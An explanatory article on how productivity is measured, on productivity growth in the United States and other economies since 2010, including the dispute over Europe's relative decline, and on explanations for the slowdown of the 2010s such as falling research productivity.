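# Productivity and economic growth since 2010, and what they imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth

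## What productivity statistics measure

Productivity is the amount of output an economy gets from each unit of input, such as an hour of work. A country can raise its income for a while by working longer hours, but in the long run productivity determines how fast income grows. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson calls productivity the speed limit on material living standards. Output per hour in the United States grew slowly in the 2010s and has grown faster since. Economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) has contributed to the faster growth, and their forecasts of its future effect range from about a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth far above anything on record. Both the history and the forecasts rely on a few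 statistics that government agencies calculate from sales, prices and hours worked.

### From spending to real output

The broadest measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The *Glossary* (2016) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figure, defines GDP as the market value of everything the economy produces in a period, minus the goods and services that producers use up in making it. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4.

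GDP measured in current dollars rises when prices rise, as well as when output does, so statisticians have to separate price from quantity. Most of their source data are in dollars, not physical units. They therefore divide the dollar value by a price index, called a deflator, to get real output, which is the value of what the economy produces after removing price changes. In an example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods*, a product has sales of $14 and a price index of 112, with the reference year set at 100. Dividing 14 by 1.12 gives $12.50 of real output in reference-year prices. If sales in the reference year were $10, spending has grown by 40 per cent but quantity by only 25 per cent.

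The price index has to compare products of equal quality. If this year's laptop costs 10 per cent more than last year's and is 10 per cent better, the price of computing has not changed and buyers are getting more of it. Quality adjustment counts the improvement as more output rather than as a higher price. The bureau generally uses price indexes with such adjustments, but any error in these indexes also distorts measured real output. If a deflator rises one percentage point a year too fast, measured growth is about one point a year too low.

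To add laptops, haircuts and steel into one total, the bureau then weights each product by its price, updates the weights every year and links the yearly changes into a chain. Weights from a distant year would give too much importance to products that have since become cheap and plentiful, such as computers.

### Output per hour and its parts

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. For the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* defines hours worked as those of employees, the self-employed and unpaid members of family businesses. These hours include coffee breaks and time lost to a broken machine, but exclude paid holidays because workers are not available for production then.

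Output per hour can rise because workers have more machines, because they have more skill, or because firms have found a better way of doing things. Growth accounting is the standard way of telling these apart. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, and in the form the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it runs:

> growth of output per hour = (capital's income share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's income share × growth of labour quality) + TFP growth

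The first term is the contribution of capital deepening, a rise in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour worked. Capital here also includes the results of research and development, but not financial assets. Statisticians weight each asset by what it would cost to rent, so a dollar's worth of computers counts for more than a dollar's worth of office building, because the rent on a computer has to recover its purchase price within a few years.

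The second term covers changes in who is doing the work. An hour of work by an experienced engineer normally adds more output than an hour by a new school-leaver, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the difference from the wages of groups that differ in age, education and sex. The last term, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Some statisticians call it multifactor productivity.

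Each input's weight should be the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 per cent. Nobody can observe this percentage directly, so the calculation uses the input's share of income instead. In a competitive market, firms add capital until the last unit just covers its cost. If that holds, and if doubling every input exactly doubles output, capital's share of income equals the percentage needed.

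In a hypothetical example of the equation, capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent. The capital stock grows by 3 per cent a year, labour quality by 0.5 per cent and TFP by 1 per cent. Hours grow by 1 per cent a year in the first case and stay constant in the second.

| Invented example, per cent a year | Hours growing | Hours flat |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capital | 3.0 | 3.0 |
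| Growth of hours | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Growth of capital per hour | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Contribution of capital deepening (× 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of labour quality (0.6 × 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Growth of output per hour** | **2.1** | **2.5** |
| Growth of total output | 3.1 | 2.5 |

When hours worked stop growing, productivity growth rises from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent because the same machines are spread over fewer hours than they would otherwise have been. Neither investment nor technological progress has sped up, and economic growth falls from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent.

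Something close to this happened in the United States in 2024 and 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital in private nonfarm business grew by 2.7 per cent in both years, but hours fell by 0.1 per cent in 2024 and rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025. Capital deepening therefore added 1.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2024 and 0.9 in 2025.

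The pandemic produced a much larger version of this effect. Hours worked fell sharply in 2020 but the stock of machines and buildings did not, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* (2025) series puts the contribution of capital per hour at 4.3 points that year. It was minus 1.2 points in 2021, when people went back to work. Measured labour quality also rose by 2.8 per cent in 2020, even though individual workers had not become more skilled, because younger and less educated workers were the most likely to lose their jobs.

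### TFP as a residual

Statisticians estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as the gain when workers and capital move from less productive firms to more productive ones.

The OECD, which publishes comparable figures for its mostly rich member countries, lists measurement residuals and specification error among the contents of total factor productivity (TFP). Faulty deflators, payroll surveys that miss some hours, and investment that the accounts do not count, such as the cost of retraining staff, all distort TFP. If firms have the market power to charge well above cost, income shares are also the wrong weights for inputs.

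Revisions give some idea of how large ordinary measurement errors are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its estimate of TFP growth in private business for 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent, after finding slightly more output and slightly fewer inputs. By March 2026 the estimate was 1.6 per cent. The total revision of 0.3 percentage points is small, but several forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth are no larger.

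TFP also depends on how hard people and machines are working. Suppose a factory goes from one shift a day to two. The statistics count the extra workers' hours, but the building and machines are the same. Output therefore rises more than measured inputs, and the difference shows up as TFP growth even though the factory's production methods haven't improved. The same happens when workers put more effort into each hour.

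A utilisation adjustment is meant to remove the effect of changes in how intensively firms use labour and capital. John Fernald's *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (2014) describes the version that economists most often use for the United States, which removes estimated changes in labour effort and in the number of hours a week that capital runs. This version does not correct for distortions from market power or from the movement of resources between firms, because the quarterly data are too limited.

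Adjusting for utilisation can turn measured productivity growth into a decline. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which continues Fernald's series, business-sector TFP grew by 1.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, but adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 per cent. By these figures, harder use of existing workers and machines accounted for more than all of the year's TFP growth. The figures are uncertain, however, because utilisation is itself estimated, and the estimates are noisy over a few quarters. Adjusted TFP fell at annual rates of more than 2 per cent in each of the last two quarters, and American firms are very unlikely to have lost productive knowledge that quickly.

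### Which part of the economy the figure covers

The headline US productivity figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, farms, households and non-profit bodies that serve households. The sector made up about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025, according to the March release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The statistics omit government services and owner-occupied housing because their productivity is hard to measure. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians estimate their output largely from what the staff are paid. Measured output then moves with labour input, and measured productivity growth is roughly zero whether or not schools and tax offices become more efficient. For owner-occupied housing, GDP includes the rent that owners in effect pay themselves, but there are no working hours to divide it by.

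International comparisons use GDP per hour worked across the whole economy because countries define the business sector differently. The OECD puts US growth on this measure at 2.2 per cent in 2024, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in nonfarm business at 3.0 per cent. The two figures are compatible. If productivity grows by 3 per cent in three-quarters of an economy and not at all in the rest, it grows by a little over 2 per cent overall. Comparing the US business figure with a European figure for the whole economy overstates the gap in productivity growth.

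GDP per hour is a less reliable measure of productivity in countries where multinational companies book large profits. In Ireland, the most extreme case, a measure of national income that removes most of the distortion came to only 57 per cent of GDP in 2024. The OECD warns against taking the country's top-ranked productivity at face value.

### Quarters, cycles and decades

US agencies publish quarterly growth as an annualised rate, the yearly growth that would result if one quarter's change continued for four quarters. This makes periods of different length comparable, but it also magnifies short-term fluctuations. In the four quarters of 2025, nonfarm business productivity changed at annualised rates of −0.9, 4.2, 5.2 and 2.8 per cent. Average productivity for the year was 2.2 per cent higher than in 2024.

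Annualising quarterly growth also magnifies errors. The first estimate of annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 per cent. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, almost entirely because of new data on output. Before annualising, the revision raised growth in the quarter only from about 0.9 to about 1.2 per cent. Growth over the full year to that quarter also changed much less, from 2.1 per cent in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 per cent.

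Even a full year's figures can mislead, because productivity moves with booms and recessions. Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, note that US labour productivity and TFP have historically risen in good times and weakened in bad ones. One reason is that firms keep staff they do not fully need when orders drop, and can then meet the recovery without hiring many more. Growth measured from the bottom of a recession to the top of a boom will look impressive, but most of it will be rebound. During the pandemic, measured productivity instead rose in the slump, which distorts comparisons that start or end there just as badly.

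The usual remedy is to compare similar points in the business cycle, normally successive peaks. On that basis, nonfarm business productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. From then it grew by 2.3 per cent a year to the third quarter of 2026, or 2.2 per cent a year to the end of 2025. The later figures are less reliable because the current cycle has not finished and nobody can yet tell how close the latest quarter is to a peak.

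Because growth compounds, the gap between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent a year has a larger effect the longer it lasts. An economy that produces $100 of real output per hour today will produce $100 × 1.015¹⁰, or about $116, after ten years at the lower rate, and $100 × 1.022¹⁰, or about $124, at the higher rate. The second figure is 7 per cent above the first, which is also Syverson's estimate of the gain in GDP per person, provided that people work as many hours as they otherwise would have. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 per cent and in about 32 years at 2.2 per cent.

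## Growth in output per hour since 2010, in the United States and elsewhere

### The United States by period

Output per hour in US nonfarm business has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group puts growth between 1995 and 2004 at nearly 3 per cent a year. Growth slowed to 1.5 per cent a year in the 2007–19 business cycle and has averaged 2.3 per cent so far in the present one.

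That is a clear improvement on the 2010s, but it is almost exactly the post-war average, and it has not made up for the earlier slow growth. If output per hour had grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 2007, it would now be about 8 per cent higher.

The 2010s look even weaker in figures for the whole economy. *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), from the Conference Board, a business research organisation, puts growth in US GDP per hour at only 0.8 per cent a year in 2011–19. The figure is lower partly because it includes government, and partly because it leaves out 2009 and 2010, when firms coming out of the financial crisis raised output with few extra workers.

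### The pandemic rise and fall

According to the Conference Board, US GDP per hour rose by 4.7 per cent in 2020 and 1.6 per cent in 2021, then fell by 0.6 per cent in 2022. It rose in 2020 only because hours worked fell by 6.5 per cent, more than the 2.2 per cent fall in GDP.

This was largely a change in who was working. Lockdowns closed restaurants, hotels and shops, where an hour of work adds relatively little to measured output, while most office work continued from home. Suppose an economy has 80 hours of office work that each produce $90 and 20 hours of restaurant work that each produce $30. Output is $7,800, or $78 an hour. If a lockdown removes half the restaurant hours, output falls to $7,500 but hours fall from 100 to 90, so output per hour rises 7 per cent, to $83. Nobody has become better at their job, and the gain disappears when the restaurants reopen. Syverson attributes most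 of the US rise and fall to this kind of effect and to changes in how hard firms were using their workers and equipment.

Europe's statistics differed from those of the US because many European governments paid firms to keep idle staff on the payroll. In the euro area, GDP per person employed fell by 5.2 per cent in 2020, while GDP per hour rose by 1.3 per cent. In the US both measures rose. Worldwide, employment fell by 1.9 per cent that year and hours by 5.9 per cent, according to The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database* (2024 edition), so output per worker is a poor guide to productivity in 2020 almost everywhere.

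Measured output per hour swung far more in some developing countries. In Colombia, it rose by 19.5 per cent in 2020 and fell by 11 per cent the next year. In India, recorded employment grew by 6.5 per cent in 2020 even as GDP shrank, and output per hour fell by nearly 10 per cent before recovering.

Because of these swings, recent US growth can look good or bad depending on the starting date. *Q1 2026* (Fleming 2026), a quarterly review for the Productivity Institute's data lab in Britain, gives three growth rates for nonfarm business up to the first quarter of 2026. Growth was 2.9 per cent over the latest year and 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, but only 1.4 per cent a year since the start of 2021, when measured productivity was still inflated. The figure from the end of 2019 is the fairest because it includes both the rise and the fall. It also roughly matches Syverson's estimate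 of 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, so the pandemic does not seem to have distorted the average since 2019 by much.

### How far the figures can move

Annualised growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent, which adds only about 0.05 percentage points to average annual growth since the end of 2019. Revisions of this size have little effect on averages over a full cycle, but they make a single quarter's headline figure weak evidence of a change in trend.

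Figures for single industries are less reliable. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter growth in manufacturing productivity from 0.3 per cent to −0.5 per cent, and lowered the second-quarter figure by 0.9 percentage points.

Errors in hours could last longer. Employers usually include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give to the monthly payroll survey, but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Bureau later revises the survey to match the insurance records. Fleming warns that this biases the estimates, possibly by more in 2024 and 2025 than before. If the revision removes people who were working, measured hours are too low and measured productivity is too high.

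Estimates of a single year's growth in other countries can differ by several percentage points. The Conference Board, using data from spring 2025, estimates that output per hour in 2024 grew by 0.6 per cent in Japan and 6.7 per cent in South Korea. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports a fall of 1.3 per cent in Japan and growth of 1.8 per cent in South Korea.

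### Manufacturing, GDP and income per person

US manufacturing has contributed almost nothing to the recovery in productivity growth. Its output per hour has grown by 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, after 0.1 per cent a year in the previous cycle, and it fell slightly over the latest year. Over the two cycles, it has risen by about 3 per cent in almost nineteen years. At the sector's average rate since 1987, 2 per cent a year, it would have risen by about 45 per cent. By Fleming's calculation, output per hour in early 2026 was still 3 per cent below its 2011 peak.

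Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the US economy, so its stagnation has only slightly reduced national productivity growth. If manufacturing productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2019, the national rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher. The faster growth since 2019 must have come almost entirely from services and other industries.

The US economy has not grown faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s. According to The Conference Board, real GDP grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in both 2011–19 and 2020–24. Growth in hours worked fell from 1.6 to 0.7 per cent a year between the two periods, and faster growth in output per hour made up the difference. The same growth took less additional work, an improvement that is easy to miss in the GDP figures.

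Population grew by between half and three-quarters of a per cent a year in both periods, so GDP per person also grew at a similar rate in each, a little under 2 per cent a year. The financial publisher Advisor Perspectives reports that real GDP rose by 2.7 per cent over the year to mid-2026, and estimates that GDP is 12.7 per cent below an extension of the pre-2008 trend.

### Other rich countries

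Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries at about the same time as in the United States and has not recovered. In the median OECD country, output per hour grew by 2.0 per cent a year in 2001–07, 1.0 per cent in 2008–19 and 0.8 per cent in 2020–24. The OECD estimates that productivity would now be 10 to 20 per cent higher if the earlier pace had continued.

The US has pulled ahead as a result. From 1995 to 2024 its output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year, against 1.1 per cent in both the European Union and Japan. Output per hour in the EU fell from about 90 per cent of the US level in 2000 to 75 per cent in 2024, and in Japan from 73 to 62 per cent. South Korea and Poland, which started much further behind, gained ground quickly. Between 1995 and 2024, output per hour nearly quadrupled in South Korea and rose more than two and a half times in Poland.

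In 2024 the gap widened again. US output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent, while it fell by 0.4 per cent in Germany, 0.7 per cent in the United Kingdom and 1.4 per cent in Italy. Output per hour grew faster than its 2010–19 average in only 11 OECD countries, and that decade was itself weak. Across the 21 countries with growth accounts, extra hours of work were the main source of GDP growth in 18, and TFP subtracted from growth in 14.

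The OECD's preliminary figures for 2025 show growth in EU output per hour rising from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent and US growth slowing from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent. Growth was about 1.3 per cent in Japan and 1.8 per cent in South Korea. There is reason for some caution about the European rise because Ireland, where multinational companies distort the national accounts, recorded the largest gain of any member country.

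Ireland can distort the European total in either direction. In the first quarter of 2026, Irish output fell by more than 13 per cent from the previous quarter. De Vries and McKeogh (2026), in *Q1 2026*, leave out the Irish industries that foreign multinationals dominate and find that euro-area output per hour rose by 0.6 per cent over the year. With those industries included, it fell by 0.2 per cent. Even without them, output per hour was only 2 per cent higher than in early 2019.

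Income per person also depends on how many people work and for how many hours. German output per hour was 95 per cent of the US level in 2024 by the Conference Board's estimate, but GDP per person was 79 per cent. A larger share of Germans have jobs, but the average German worker works 1,332 hours a year, compared with 1,796 for the average American worker.

### The dispute over Europe's decline

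In 2026 several economists argued publicly about whether Europe has fallen behind at all. The answer depends on how output in different currencies is compared. Market exchange rates are unsuitable because they fluctuate for financial reasons, so statisticians use purchasing power parities (PPPs), the exchange rates at which a basket of goods costs the same in two countries. In 2024, goods that cost $100 in the United States cost £66.40 in Britain, which gives a PPP of 0.664 pounds to the dollar, compared with a market rate of 0.782.

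Such a comparison can be tracked over time with either a current-price or a constant-price series. A current-price series converts each year's GDP at that year's PPP. A constant-price series converts GDP at PPP for one year only, then extends it to other years using each country's real growth rate. The OECD figures that show the EU falling from 90 to 75 per cent are constant-price.

The two methods show very different trends. Seth Ackerman, in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, compares the GDP of 17 western European countries with that of the United States. In current prices, the two were almost equal in 2004, 2014 and 2024. In constant prices, Europe's GDP was 14 per cent larger than America's in 2004, 5.5 per cent larger in 2014 and about 4 per cent smaller in 2024.

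Paul Krugman's *Europe v America* attributes the conflict to differences in what the two economies produce. In his simplified example, each has 100 workers. Every European makes one unit of ordinary goods. Half the Americans do the same, and the other half make technology that initially sells at the same price, so each economy produces 100. Then productivity in technology doubles and its price halves. US output rises to 150 at the old prices, but its technology still exchanges for 50 units of ordinary goods, so at each year's prices the two economies' output is equal in value. Europeans share in the gain because they pay less for technology.

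The example also shows how a constant-price series can mislead about the past. At the later prices, US output in the first year was only 75, because its 50 units of technology count for half as much. Europe therefore appears to have been a third richer than the United States that year, even though workers in both places earned the same wage.

Ackerman puts more weight on the price indexes. National statistical offices adjust for quality in such different ways that their real growth rates may not be comparable. A country whose price index falls too slowly will report too little real growth. Between 2008 and 2018, official prices for mobile phones fell by 18 per cent in Australia, 52 per cent in the United States and more than 90 per cent in the United Kingdom, although manufacturers sell much the same phones everywhere.

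Some evidence favours Ackerman's explanation over Krugman's. The Penn World Table, a database at the University of Groningen, has a series that holds product prices constant over time but takes relative price levels from the international surveys, so it should remove the effect in Krugman's example. If that effect were the main cause, Europe would still decline relative to the United States in this series. According to Ackerman, western European output per hour instead rose from 92 per cent of the US level in the early 2010s to 94 per cent in the early 2020s.

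A similar conflict appears in comparisons of countries that make much the same things. From 2005 to 2023, Italian output per hour fell by about 11 per cent relative to Germany's when measured with national deflators, but hardly changed when measured with PPPs. De Nardis (2026), in *Purchasing Power Parities or National Deflators?*, finds the discrepancy in household consumption, investment and public services, and shows that differences in the weights on these categories cannot explain it. He concludes that PPPs are more reliable for comparing such similar economies.

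In *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano reject current-price series as a measure of growth because the prices used to value output change every year. With national deflators, French output per hour has grown by 0.85 per cent a year and American by 1.93 per cent. At current purchasing power parities, with inflation left in, the rates are 3.75 and 3.89 per cent. They argue that these two rates are nearly equal entirely because of price movements, which don't measure how much either country produced.

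This argument assumes that the national deflators are right, which Ackerman disputes. If French statisticians miss improvements in quality, measured French real growth is too low, and the price movements that Aghion and his co-authors set aside would partly reflect that error. They reply that the error would have to be about a percentage point every year for decades, and that nobody has proposed a quality adjustment anywhere near that size. The Italian case weakens their reply a little, because the two methods differ there by about 0.6 points a year even though Italy and Germany follow common EU statistical rules. But this does not prove that the deflators are wrong, since PPP surveys have weaknesses too, especially for services such as hospitals and schools, where it is hard to find the same product in two countries.

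Krugman, in *Europe Versus America*, accepts that European productivity has grown more slowly but disputes that Europeans have become poorer relative to Americans. In constant prices, Dutch workers were 25 per cent more productive than Americans in 2000, a figure he finds implausible but his critics accept. He cites survey data in which average household income grew by 3.1 per cent a year in the Netherlands and 3.3 per cent in the United States between 2000 and 2021, before adjusting for inflation, which was slightly lower in Europe.

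US output per hour has therefore probably grown faster than Europe's, but how much faster is uncertain. The OECD warns that the exact gap depends on the year chosen for the PPPs. The fall from 90 to 75 per cent does not show that Europe's relative living standard fell by a sixth. The evidence in this dispute also cannot establish what has happened since the US recovery began in 2022, because the last worldwide price survey covers 2021 and the Penn World Table relies on national growth rates after that.

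### China, India and poorer countries

The table shows The Conference Board's figures for growth in output per hour. The last column is a simple average of the annual figures, including those for the pandemic years.

| Output per hour, growth in per cent a year | 2000–07 | 2011–19 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| United States | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Euro area | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
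| Japan | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| China | 9.5 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| India | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Latin America | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Among the large economies here, only the United States had clearly faster productivity growth after 2019 than in the 2010s. China's productivity is still growing much faster than any rich country's, but its growth rate has fallen in each period. India's average is low in large part because of the collapse of 2020 and rapid growth in recorded employment since. Its total GDP grew by 8.8 per cent in 2023 and 6.7 per cent in 2024.

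Figures for output per hour in poorer countries are less precise than their decimal places imply, because many people work on family farms or for themselves and nobody records their hours. For 2024, the Conference Board shows no change in average hours per worker in China or India, so its estimates of growth in output per hour that year are in effect estimates of growth in output per worker.

More recent data are available for GDP than for productivity. The World Bank expects world growth to slow from 2.9 per cent in 2025 to 2.5 per cent in 2026, mainly because conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). It forecasts 2026 growth of 4.2 per cent in China, 6.6 per cent in India and 0.8 per cent in the euro area (VOV World), and 2.2 per cent in the United States (The Standard).

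The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) finds that many developing countries outside China and India have stopped catching up with rich ones. Fortune (2026) reports from the same study that a quarter of all developing economies and a third of low-income ones will be poorer at the end of 2026 than before the pandemic. The Bank expects the 2020s to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s.

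The poorest countries can have fast GDP growth without catching up with rich ones. In January the World Bank forecast growth of 5.6 per cent a year for low-income countries in 2026–27, according to BusinessDay's *… Says global growth to remain steady over next two years*, though this was before the rise in energy prices. Their populations are also growing quickly, so income per person grows more slowly than GDP. In developing economies as a group, income per person is about 12 per cent of the level in advanced ones. If a country at that level increased its income per person 1.5 percentage points a year faster than rich countries, it would take about 47 years to reach 24 per cent of their level.

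### Comparison with past accelerations

No large economy has yet had growth in output per hour outside the range seen in the past. The United States has come closest to breaking with its recent trend. Fleming uses a statistical filter to separate the trend from short-term fluctuations and estimates trend growth of 2.5 per cent in early 2026, the highest since the boom of 1997–2005. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, where there are no later data, and growth over four quarters has since slowed from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

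Even a lasting rate of 2.5 per cent would have precedents, as Syverson notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, brought growth above that rate for a decade or longer. US output per hour would have to grow by roughly 4.5 per cent a year from now through the end of 2029 for the present cycle to average 3 per cent a year, about the pace of 1995–2004.

Europe's productivity growth of 1.4 per cent in 2025, which may still be revised, is only slightly above the 1.2 per cent a year that the OECD records for the EU in 2010–19. China's productivity grew by 9.5 per cent a year in the early 2000s, far above any recent US rate, but China was then adopting machinery and methods that richer countries already had.

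## Why productivity growth was slow in the 2010s

Growth in US output per hour roughly halved between the boom of 1995–2004 and the 2007–19 business cycle. Economists have proposed four main causes: the gains from early computing and the internet ran out, firms invested too little after the 2008 financial crisis, good practice spread more slowly between firms, and research yielded less growth for the same effort. All four could be true, but they differ in how long they would slow growth. Statisticians may also have missed some product improvements, although the OECD reports broad agreement that the slowdown is not merely a statistical artefact.

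### How much was capital and how much TFP

*The U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2021), by Shawn Sprague of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compares 2005–18 with the boom of 1997–2005. It attributes about two-thirds of the slowdown in growth of output per hour to slower growth in total factor productivity and about one-third to weaker capital deepening.

It does not follow that a shortage of investment caused a third of the problem. When TFP grows more slowly, new machines add less to output and firms buy fewer of them. In the long run, capital tends to grow about as fast as output. If capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour quality is constant, then:

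> growth of output per hour = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth of output per hour

which means that output per hour grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 0.6. A fall of one percentage point in TFP growth eventually lowers productivity growth by about 1.7 points, and growth accounting records 0.7 points of that as weaker capital deepening. This is 40 per cent of the total, slightly more than capital's share in Sprague's figures. A slowdown in TFP could therefore have produced the whole pattern, although capital takes years to adjust.

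### The end of the first computing boom

In the late 1990s, makers of computers and chips improved their products very fast, while shops, banks and warehouses used the cheap equipment to reorganise their work. This reorganisation raises productivity growth only while it is under way. If computerised stock control makes a retailer 10 per cent more productive over ten years, its productivity grows about one percentage point a year faster for that decade. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, though the retailer keeps the gain.

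The timing fits this explanation well, because the surge in TFP ended about three years before the recession began. John Fernald dates its end to the last quarter of 2004, as Robert Gordon and Kenneth Ryu note in the Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *International Productivity Monitor* (2026). Gordon had argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the surge was temporary and that growth would at best return to the slower rates of 1973–96. If he is right, growth in the 2010s was close to normal.

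Productivity growth also slowed in computer manufacturing. After correcting the official price indexes, Gordon and Ryu find that output per hour in the computer and electronics industry grew by 18.7 per cent a year in 1987–2005 and by 9.4 per cent a year in 2005–23.

The slowdown was too broad for fading gains from computing to be the only cause. Productivity growth fell after 2005 in all 19 manufacturing industries that Gordon and Ryu examine, and some of the largest falls were in petroleum refining and textiles. Productivity growth also halved in the median OECD country, and many OECD countries had gained much less from computing in the 1990s than the United States had.

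### Weak investment after the financial crisis

A financial crisis can reduce productivity growth because banks lend less and firms with idle machines have no reason to buy new ones. Workers then use older equipment for longer. Firms may also postpone doing research and adopting new methods, which lowers TFP.

Low investment may have been mostly a result of slow growth. In US manufacturing, real investment growth fell from 5.0 per cent a year in 1987–2005 to 1.0 per cent in 2005–23. But output growth also fell, from 4.1 to 1.3 per cent, and firms that expect to sell little more have little need for new capacity. The slowdown also began before the crisis, and research spending did not collapse. In the same journal, Danial Lashkari and Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed show that research spending, both per worker and relative to output, was higher in 2022 than in 1987 in the fastest-growing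 manufacturing industries and in the rest.

The recession distorted the productivity figures for the early 2010s. Firms cut hours by more than output in 2008–09, so productivity jumped, and then they rehired from 2010. In manufacturing, output per hour rose by 8 per cent between 2009 and 2010. Measuring growth from 2010 leaves out the jump but includes the reversal, which makes the decade's productivity growth look weaker than it was. Average growth from 2007 to 2019, which includes both, was still low.

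### Business dynamism and the spread of good practice

An economy's productivity can rise without any new invention if workers move to more productive firms, or if weaker firms copy stronger ones. Suppose half of an industry's workers produce $60 an hour and the other half $40. If a tenth of the workforce moves from the weaker firms to the stronger ones and becomes as productive as the workers already there, average output rises from $50 to $52 an hour. Business dynamism is the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close. When it falls, fewer workers move to more productive firms.

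The OECD cites research showing that weak firms that would once have closed have stayed open, holding back TFP in its member countries, but it calls this only a partial explanation. Gordon and Ryu cite evidence that the movement of labour between firms in US manufacturing now contributes less to TFP growth than it used to.

A related theory, often called "the best versus the rest", is that leading firms kept improving in the 2000s and 2010s while the others fell behind. Lashkari and Pearce tested it on publicly traded US manufacturers, comparing 1987–2007 with 2010–22. They defined leaders as the 10% of firms with the most employees in each industry. Productivity growth fell sharply among both the leaders and the rest, and ranking firms by revenue instead made little difference.

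The result changed when Lashkari and Pearce ranked firms by productivity. The most productive firms kept growing, and the others accounted for 88 per cent of the slowdown in output per hour. Lashkari and Pearce give this result little weight because the most productive firms are small, employ few people and change from year to year.

That dismissal seems too quick, because if good practice has stopped spreading, one would expect a small group of firms to keep advancing while the great majority stagnates. Their test does rule out the idea that the biggest companies pulled away from everyone else. It provides little evidence about start-ups, since the sample contains only listed firms and the main calculation leaves out firms that enter or leave the sample.

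### Falling research productivity

The most influential explanation concerns research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb set it out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), starting from an identity:

> economic growth = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity here means growth per unit of research effort. Many theories of growth assume it is constant, in which case doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

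For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors use average TFP growth in each decade as their measure of growth. They measure research effort by dividing national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This spending is mostly on research and development (R&D) but also covers software, books and films. In the 2017 working-paper version, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year. TFP growth therefore fell to 23/41 of its original rate, a little over half.

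An economy-wide figure for research productivity could mislead if the extra researchers were working on a growing number of products. Each product might then have no more researchers than before, and research on it might be as productive as ever. *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, raises a similar doubt, noting that US R&D spending has stayed near 2.5 per cent of GDP for decades.

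Bloom and his co-authors therefore also looked at single products, most famously computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the combined research effort of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Since growth was constant, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The estimated fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which of the industry's spending they count as chip research.

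"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in raising crop yields, and at similar rates in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 per cent of the listed companies sampled. Chips may be an extreme case because research effort there grew so fast. If each discovery makes the next one harder, research productivity will fall fastest where researchers are making the most progress.

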